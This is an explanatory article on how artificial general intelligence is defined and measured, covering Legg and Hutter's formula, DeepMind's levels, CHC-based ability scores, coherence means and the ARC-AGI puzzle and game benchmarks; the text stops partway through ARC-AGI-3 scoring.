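# Artificial general intelligence: what current systems lack and how to tell when a system has reached it

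## What "general" means and how present systems work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across the range of mental work. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed his company had reached it, and within days Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*; Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). ARC Prize, which makes the best-known AGI benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), tested GPT-6 Astra, the model behind both statements, and declined to call it AGI (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

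People can disagree in this way without disputing any test results, because AGI has no agreed definition and no accepted test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, attributes much, but not all, of the apparent disagreement about AGI to differing definitions. It also found that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

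### The term

Mark Gubrud was the first to use the phrase "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 paper on military technology. He meant systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase in 2001 and suggested it to Ben Goertzel as a book title, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). The book, published in 2007, emphasized learning. It described an AGI as a system that would have some understanding and control of itself and could learn to solve problems it knew nothing about when it was built.

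Both versions contrast AGI with "narrow" AI, which does one kind of task. Legg and Marcus Hutter give the example of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Breadth is separate from skill. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He concludes that AGI came with the first machines that mastered language, a position he and Peter Norvig had already taken in 2023. Most researchers also want some standard of skill, and they disagree about how high to set it.

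### How a present system works

The systems in this dispute are built around large language models, which are very large mathematical functions. A model takes in text in small pieces and outputs a probability for every piece that might come next. The numbers inside the function are its weights, and training sets them. The developer's software gives the model a passage, compares its prediction with the piece that actually comes next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that piece more likely. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Predicting text well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, which is why Agüera y Arcas treats language as a gateway to everything else. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees in Musser's article, arguing that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first.

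This first stage is pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists two more ingredients, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is work to keep the model's behavior in line with what people intend. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks, lets it make many attempts, rewards the ones that succeed, and adjusts the weights to make whatever led to reward more likely. The method works best when a computer can check success, as with a program that must pass its tests or a proof that must hold. Fried reports that Astra's training run used more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors on which AI companies train their models, at a site in Texas, and that other AI models played a significant part in supervising the run.

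A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so anything it learns from a user during a conversation has to stay in its context window, the limited amount of text and other input it can take into account at once. When a task involves more material than the window can hold, the surrounding software can replace older material with a summary (developers call this compaction), or the model can write notes and reread them later.

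That surrounding software, called the harness, turns a model into an agent. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model replies with an action, such as a web search or a few lines of code. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the context window, and the model then chooses the next step. This loop repeats until the job is done or the budget runs out. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of an agent. OpenAI emphasizes that the system does tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and choice of tools.

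### A measure with no people in it

How broad do a system's abilities have to be before they count as general? The most abstract answer is from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They began from some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, and boiled them down to an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned the phrase into a formula:

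Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Its parts are these:

- π is the agent: any rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and produces the next action, or odds over possible next actions. A program qualifies. So does a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the odds of the next observation and reward for any history. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. Always guessing one head is right half the time.
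- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so that an endless game cannot produce an infinite score.
- E is the set of all such environments that follow computable rules. Chance may play a part in them, as with the coins.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. A trillion zeros in a row have a low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A long random string has no such shortcut.
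- Υ(π) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. Suppose one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 20. An agent that collects half the possible reward in the simpler one adds about 0.0005 to its score. Collecting all the possible reward in the more complex one adds about 0.000001, which is roughly 500 times less.

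Nobody can average evenly over infinitely many environments, so some weighting is necessary. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. After 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person expects 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but 58 is the wrong answer on an intelligence test. Under this weighting, an agent that favors simple explanations does well on average.

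No one can calculate the score, because finding K(μ) would require running every program shorter than the best one known to see whether any of them produces the same description. Some of those programs never stop, and no general procedure can tell in advance which ones. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this obstacle, the halting problem, as the reason the measure is incomputable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the formula as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, and proposes a workable substitute. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) had already suggested replacing K with Levin's Kt complexity, which also counts a program's running time and so avoids the problem of programs that never stop.

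A substitute of this kind does not address a further objection, made in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013), that the weighting gives very high weight to the simplest problems and uses no actual measure of difficulty. Legg and Hutter deliberately distinguished complexity from difficulty, since an intricate environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy. Their reasoning is sound, but an agent can still earn most of its score in environments that nobody would find interesting.

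The formula is appealing largely because it doesn't refer to humans, so it would apply equally to a dog, a chatbot or something far more intelligent than any human. This is also its weakness for judging AGI. Even if someone could compute that a system had a universal intelligence of 0.3, an employer wouldn't know from that score whether the system could do an accountant's job.

### DeepMind's levels

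Legg later helped write "Levels of AGI", a framework that compares AI systems with people. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that proposed it, reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI. The framework is a grid that rates systems by performance (how well they do a task) and generality (how many tasks they do that well). Its examples are approximate and date from 2023.

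| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none yet |
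| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold | none yet |

Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" until a 2025 revision, and summaries such as the one by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute still use the old name.

Above Level 1, the percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so its English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English. The system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks. In 2023, language models were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them Level 1 overall. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reads the framework as putting systems from about 2024 at the same level.

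A grade of this sort is much easier to interpret than Υ but still hard to assign. Morris and colleagues concede that unambiguous grading would need a standard set of tasks, which did not exist when they wrote and which they did not supply. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, credits the framework for treating generality as an explicit axis and grading autonomy separately, but finds that it does not fully specify how percentiles translate into levels. It also finds no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Both remain tied to the institution that wrote the framework, which also builds some of the models being graded.

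### Six choices behind every measure

Any criterion for AGI, including this one, must specify the same six things, and changing one of them can change whether a system qualifies.

1. *Which tasks.* Morris and colleagues count mental tasks and leave out physical ones, though they insist on "metacognitive" abilities such as learning a new task or knowing when to ask for help. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed a set of tests that includes cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, for which a system needs a body. OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work, which leaves the standing of artistic or emotional skills unclear. ARC Prize goes by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

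2. *Which people.* Morris and colleagues compare a system with those who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The difference is large. A mediocre translator from Finnish would beat nearly everyone in a representative sample from most countries, and perhaps nobody in a sample of working translators. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, prefers the skilled group, on the ground that employers do not hire people at random.

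3. *What level.* Performance is a continuous scale, and the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles are conventions. Morris and colleagues think that their Level 2 captures many of the older definitions, while OpenAI's charter fits Level 4 better. Two people who both say "human level" may therefore be two rungs apart.

4. *Average or weakest ability.* A system that scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth averages 90, and it may still fail at any job that needs the tenth. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) avoids averaging. It takes the worst result within each family of abilities (reasoning, memory, tool use and so on) and sets a separate threshold for every family. The "most tasks" of Morris and colleagues is more forgiving. This choice matters a great deal for current AI, whose abilities are jagged: far above human level in some areas and below it in others.

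5. *Bare model or whole system.* GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC Prize's test was 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long conversations, the best score was 99.9%. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, because that is what people use and because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They admit the awkward result that a model's intelligence then depends on its harness, rather as if a person became more intelligent on picking up a calculator. Some enthusiasts argue that the raw intelligence for AGI already exists and lacks only the right scaffolding. Todd's answer is that until somebody builds the scaffolding, the AGI does not exist either.

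6. *Ability or actual effect.* A system might be able to do a job that law, cost or custom keeps it from doing. Morris and colleagues count the ability alone, since otherwise a licensing rule could decide whether a machine is intelligent. Sarma and colleagues distinguish technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society, and cite a 2023 survey that shows how far apart these can lie. AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well, it was 2116. Both dates are old forecasts, but the 69 years between them come largely from what the survey asked.

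### Whether "general" is the right goal

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argues for dropping the word "general" because human intelligence is itself specialised. Evolution tuned people for survival in the physical world. Walking feels easier to people than chess, but chess proved much easier for computers, a pattern roboticists know as Moravec's paradox. Ordinary software beats Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever. Bats navigate by echo, which people do poorly. On this view, people call the human mind general because they have defined generality by what humans can do.

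Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of any of these, and that people can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is best on every problem, and infer that a system with finite resources does better to specialise.

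The theorem supports their argument less than they suggest, because it averages equally over all possible problems. The vast majority of these have no pattern to learn, and no one wants an AI for them. Even Legg and Hutter's measure, the most universal available, heavily favours simple environments. The point about humans is stronger, because "general" in AGI has always meant something like "as broad as we are", and it would be clearer to say so.

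Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also fill gaps where people have no ability. They would measure it by how fast a system adapts to a new task, which is more definite than performance on an ever-growing list of tests. But the definition still compares AI with people, and someone still has to decide which tasks are important, so most of the six choices still have to be made.

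Human-level ability is also a useful benchmark in practice because people do the economy's jobs, though Goertzel calls it "an arbitrary point" and it probably is one on a scale of possible minds. Todd argues that AI with a narrower range than a person's remains a tool that makes its user more productive, as earlier technologies did. AI that can do almost everything a person can do might act independently, and would be more like an additional worker. It could also take over AI research and so speed up the development of its successors.

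This reply supports treating human breadth as a threshold for large consequences, though perhaps not the only one. Todd grants that AI could be transformative without being very general, such as a system that is superb at scientific research but cannot do most other jobs.

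## Scoring a system's mental abilities against people's

Psychologists have been measuring people's mental abilities for over a century, so anyone who takes human breadth as the threshold for AGI can start from many existing tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to use them. Its more than 30 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of intelligence that the paper uses. The paper defines AGI as matching the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult's mental abilities, and it scores systems against that standard from 0% to 100%.

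### Where the ten abilities come from

The theory is called Cattell-Horn-Carroll, or CHC, after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that takes many people's scores on many different tests and looks for a small set of underlying abilities that could produce the pattern of scores. Some scores rise and fall together. For example, people who know many words also tend to know many facts about history and science, which suggests that one broad ability lies behind both.

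CHC arranges the results in three layers. The bottom layer has dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction (working out a rule from examples) or scanning a complicated picture for a path. The middle layer has broader abilities, such as reasoning, short-term memory and speed. The top layer is a single general factor, because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the rest. Almost all the major clinical intelligence tests moved towards CHC in the late 1990s and 2000s, explicitly or implicitly. Some psychologists criticise the theory, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite them without discussing the dispute.

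The general factor is why an hour-long intelligence test can give a psychologist some idea of how well a person will do at tasks the test doesn't include.

### How a system earns points

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each of them 10% of the score. They split each ability into narrower ones, and a system earns points mostly by reaching pass marks. The table gives one test for each broad ability and the points, out of ten, that two OpenAI models earned for that ability.

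| Domain | One of the tests | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Top mark in Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American school students take, in two sciences | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | At least 4 out of 6 on essays from a graduate admissions test | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Over 90% on a set of algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 90th percentile of people on pattern puzzles | 0 | 7 |
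| Working memory | 85% at spotting when a sight or sound matches the one two steps earlier | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Reciting a limerick after 48 hours' worth of other experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | False answers to under 5% of short factual questions, without web search | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Over 80% at reading clock faces | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Under 5.83% of words wrong when transcribing clear speech | 0 | 6 |
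| Speed | Closing browser tabs as fast as an average well-educated adult | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Induction, for example, is worth four points and is tested with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern by supplying the missing shape in a grid. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two private sets of these puzzles and present them both as pictures and in words. In each format, a system below the median person gets no points, a system between the 50th and 90th percentiles gets one, and a system at the 90th or above gets two.

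In the tests of long-term memory storage, the tester shows the system something (a phone number, a short story, several faces with names), gives it days' worth of other experience, and then asks about it in a new session, so that the system can't read the answer from its context window. In the speed tests, any time a model spends "thinking" before an easy answer counts against it.

Together these pass marks set a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests, and few graduates would meet them all. The top AP mark puts a student in roughly the top fifth of those who took the exam, and full marks on Raven's require scoring in the top tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which takes more than a college degree.

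The named datasets are only a way to check whether a system can do the underlying tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a good result on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they invite graders to use the best tests available at the time. This should help the definition outlast any one benchmark, but it also means two graders can give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable.

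### What the 57% was made of

GPT-5's largest gain over GPT-4 was seven points in reasoning, followed by six each in mathematics and auditory processing. Of the 43 points it still lacked, 39 were in memory, perception and speed. It earned nothing for long-term memory storage, since its weights stayed fixed after training. It also earned nothing for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the factual questions, six times the permitted rate. (Adam Khoja is also an author of the definition.) GPT-5 passed the speed tests in reading, writing and arithmetic but failed the other seven, which include reaction times and moving a mouse pointer.

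Some of the points lost on reasoning may have been lost because of weak perception. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's puzzles when they were described in words than when they were shown as pictures, and that the models beat most people when given the puzzles in words.

The pass marks also hide a good deal of progress. On part of SPACE, a spatial reasoning benchmark, people average 88.9%. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 43.8%, and GPT-5 scored 70.8%. The pass mark is 80%, so both models failed, and GPT-5 got zero out of two for visual reasoning. A somewhat better model could gain several points at once. Khoja and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI, but the score is closer to a count of tests passed and doesn't measure how hard the remaining tests are.

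These figures are out of date. In August 2026 the web page that Hendrycks, Song and colleagues keep for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seems to be no official score for any 2026 model. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 in a harness would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but he highly doubted that it would reach 100%. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. He and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close every gap except long-term memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024.

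### Percentiles instead of a total

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their own list of ten abilities, which they call faculties, in March 2026. They drew on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as on test scores. Eight of the faculties are building blocks:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
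- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, holding back a response, and switching between ways of thinking

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

The two lists of ten overlap only partly. Hendrycks and colleagues give a combined 30 points to knowledge, literacy and mathematics, the areas where models trained on huge amounts of text do best. Burnell and colleagues treat knowledge as part of memory and have no faculty for mathematics, but they list attention, metacognition and social cognition as separate faculties. In Hendrycks and colleagues' older scheme, social skill is worth two points for theory of mind (keeping track of what other people know and believe), plus whatever it adds to the scores for common sense and recognising faces.

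They propose to measure the faculties in three steps:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, meaning that nobody has published them and no model can have trained on them. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school.
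3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles, each with a margin of error. Some of the error comes from tasks that are badly designed or that measure something other than the intended faculty. More comes from the models, because the same model can give very different results when it repeats a complex task.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. That is correct for each faculty separately, but far fewer people would be above the median in all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be. People's abilities are positively correlated, so the real share is larger, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be only about one person in eleven. A system with this profile would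 be more evenly capable than most of the people in the sample.

The framework is still mostly a plan. The profiles in the paper are of three hypothetical systems, and nobody appears to have published a full profile of a real one since. Useful tests already exist for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but many of the good ones are public, so models may have been trained on them. When they announced the framework, Burnell and colleagues said the shortage of tests was worst for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

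DeepMind and Kaggle, a site that runs data-science competitions, offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those five abilities. The contest has produced some, and in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, the blogger zxsimon describes winning the prize for executive functions with a partner. A profile also requires a representative sample of adults to take every test, so that the system's scores can be compared with people's.

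### How much a single zero should cost

People quoted the 57% total rather than the profile, which is harder to quote. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to how Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that total. Adding up the scores for ten equally weighted domains is the same as taking their arithmetic mean, so a strength in one domain can make up for a total failure in another.

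The imaginary system that scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so the single zero makes it 0.

Both are members of one family, the generalised means. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. At p = 0 it would require dividing by zero, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes weaknesses more, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages M(p) over the range from −1 to 1 and calls the result a measure of coherence.

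| System | p = 1 (arithmetic) | p = 0.5 | p = 0 (geometric) | p = −1 (harmonic) | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |
| Invented system: nine 100s and a 0 | 90 | 81 | 0 | 0 | about 36 |

(Fourati worked from an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5.)

GPT-5 has a geometric mean of 16 even though one of its ten domain scores is zero, because Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of one millionth of full marks. Without the floor, a single zero would make the whole mean zero. The geometric mean uses the tenth root of each score, and the tenth root of a millionth is about 0.25. With a floor a million times smaller, GPT-5 would get 4 instead of 16, so its result mostly reflects an arbitrary constant. The coherence score is much less sensitive to the floor, and removing it altogether would lower that score by only a point or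 two.

A related problem is that the geometric mean depends heavily on whether a score is zero or just above zero. If the invented system's score in its weak domain rose from 0 to 1, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 63. Raising that score from 1 to 100 would add only 37 more. Fourati simulates a similar change for GPT-5 by raising its long-term memory storage score from 0 to 30. The arithmetic mean of the published scores would then rise from 57 to 60, and the geometric mean from 0 to about 54.

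This sensitivity would be reasonable if a zero always meant that an ability was absent, but here it often means that a system missed a pass mark. When Fourati also applies geometric means inside the domains, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70 to 19 because of a zero on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is worth a single point. In that test, the rule for sorting cards changes without warning, and the test-taker has to notice from the feedback. A reasoning score of 19 is strange for a system that got full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind.

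To support his measure, Fourati points out that GPT-5's coherence score of 24 is close to the 18% that its Pro version scored on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning benchmark, and that GPT-4's 7 is close to its 6% on another. This is weak evidence because the percentages have no common unit, and a benchmark's makers can raise or lower scores by choosing easier or harder puzzles.

His better argument is that abilities depend on one another. In people, poor working memory holds back reasoning and learning, and a complex machine is often only as good as its weakest part. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They compare a mind to an engine with defective parts, and concede that a system with a total of 90% but a zero for long-term memory storage would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. To address this, they publish the ten domain scores beside the total.

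That seems the better remedy, because no single exponent can suit every weakness. An accountant could do the job perfectly well without a sense of rhythm, but not if he forgot each client overnight, whatever his other talents.

### Whether tests made for people suit machines

All of this assumes that a list of human abilities suits a machine. CHC is based on how test scores vary among people, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold for AI. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues do not assume the same of AI, so they give reasoning no extra weight.

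There is some evidence that machine abilities cluster too. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many capabilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computing used in pretraining, so they tend to improve together. This doesn't show that the abilities divide up along human lines, and GPT-5's profile suggests they don't. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for remembering anything from the day before, a combination that would suggest a neurological problem in a person.

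Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they do not rely on clustering, because they test the narrow abilities one by one instead of inferring them from a few puzzles. That is a good reply for the abilities on their list, but a machine's high score is much weaker evidence about untested abilities than the same score in a person. These tests are therefore better at ruling AGI out than at confirming it. Todd guesses that even 100% would not be enough for AGI, since some of the missing abilities will be hard to turn into a benchmark. Burnell and colleagues think that falling behind people in any one faculty would show that a system lacks human generality, but they say researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to practical work.

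Contamination is a more familiar problem. If a model has seen the test questions during training, a high score may only show that it remembers the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues name mostly public datasets, and they write that AI companies sometimes "juice" their numbers by training on very similar material. They advise graders to rephrase questions or use similar new ones, and they make many of the points conditional on checks for memorisation. Burnell and colleagues think public tests are not good enough, so they insist on held-out ones. Outsiders cannot inspect the questions in held-out tests, and the independent audit is meant to make up for that.

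Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and agree that other weights could be reasonable. The choice of weights greatly affects the total. GPT-5 would have scored 97% on knowledge, literacy and mathematics alone, and 40% on the other seven domains. Dropping only speed, which Burnell and colleagues measure separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, would have raised its total from 57% to 60%. The weights inside the domains are odder. Planning a sequence of actions and moving a mouse pointer quickly are worth one point each, while transcribing speech is worth four.

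Tools raise the harder question of whether a test is measuring the system alone or the system together with its tools. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off web search for most tests of knowledge and memory, but allow it for questions about current affairs. They argue that a system can use one strength to cover for a weakness, for example by searching for facts it cannot recall reliably or keeping a whole project in its context window because it cannot store anything for longer. They call these workarounds "capability contortions", which they think create a brittle illusion of generality.

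Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, but they also recognize that tools can change what a test measures. If a model can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches. They would decide test by test which tools to allow, and give the human sample the same ones.

The two approaches could give very different results for a current agent that writes notes to itself and rereads them in its next session. Burnell and colleagues assess how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism, so good notes would count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues forbid external tools in their storage tests and envision memory as something like a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. A strict grader could therefore give the agent zero for storage, while a lenient one who treated the notes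 as part of the system could give it most of the ten points.

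## Testing how fast a system learns unfamiliar tasks

The tests in the previous section mostly measure what a system can already do. François Chollet, the AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a high score on such a test is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by training it on more data. A program that has practised on millions of games of Go may beat every human player, but its record is almost no evidence of how it would handle a game it had never seen. If one player needs fifty games to reach a certain standard and another needs fifty million, Chollet would call the first more intelligent, even though they now play equally well.

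François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks, taking into account what it already knew. ARC Prize bases its definition of AGI on this, describing a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Such a system needs no particular knowledge. It could fail every exam that Hendrycks and colleagues set and still qualify if it could learn the material as fast as a person does.

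Such testing is difficult because someone has to keep producing tasks that no developer has prepared a system for. The three ARC-AGI benchmarks so far are an attempt to do this.

### Two sets of puzzles

Chollet published the first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows the solver usually about three pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only what *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls core knowledge, which includes notions such as objects, shapes and simple counting that children typically have before the age of four. Two people tried the private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%.

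The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that only predicted text did badly regardless of size. Scores rose sharply in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, reasoning models that work through a problem at length before they answer. By early 2026 the best models were scoring above 96%.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format of the first set but required more steps of reasoning. A person takes about five minutes to solve an average puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the first set. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 54%, at about $30 a puzzle, with a harness that made it repeatedly revise its answers. This set was also mostly solved soon after its release. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal,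 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with a system that runs offline and scored 91.25%, up from 24% for the previous year's winner.

Some of this progress probably came from training data, in the way Chollet described. While reasoning about one puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. These are the correct colours in ARC puzzles, but ARC Prize had not given the model the colour code or the name of the benchmark. Chollet and colleagues infer that its training data contained a good deal of ARC material.

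The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a developer can also have a model write new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. The model will then have practised on puzzles that resemble the secret test puzzles, although it has never seen the secret ones. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, by accident or design, but can't tell how much it helped.

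### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. "There are no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals," according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and the later levels combine what the player learned in the earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games.

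In the game cd82, one key rotates a container and another pours paint. The player wins by turning the container the right way and pouring so as to copy a picture in the corner. To find this out, an agent has to do four things that ARC Prize wants to test:

- explore, by pressing keys to see what happens
- build a model of the game, by working out what each key does in general
- set a goal, by guessing that the picture in the corner is something to copy
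- plan a series of turns and pours, and change the plan if it fails

ARC Prize has made 25 of the games public and keeps the rest hidden, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones, so practicing on the public games should help less than practicing on the puzzles did.

### Scoring by the number of moves

A system could use many resources more or less efficiently, including time, computing power and money. ARC Prize chose to count moves. Each key press or click counts as one, while thinking and calculation are free. This penalises a system that tries everything until something works. For each level that an agent completes, the basic formula is:

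level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of moves in the human baseline and a is the number the agent took. Suppose the baseline is 10 moves. An agent that also takes 10 scores 100%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. Without the square, the second agent would score 50%, which ARC Prize thought too generous for such inefficient play. In official tests, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human number of moves, so the lowest possible score for completing a level is 4%. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the example of an agent that takes 100 moves and scores 1%, which wouldn't arise in an official test.

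An agent that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% for a level, which can make up for a clumsy level elsewhere in the same game. (The formula in the paper caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%, but the text gives the limit as 115%.)

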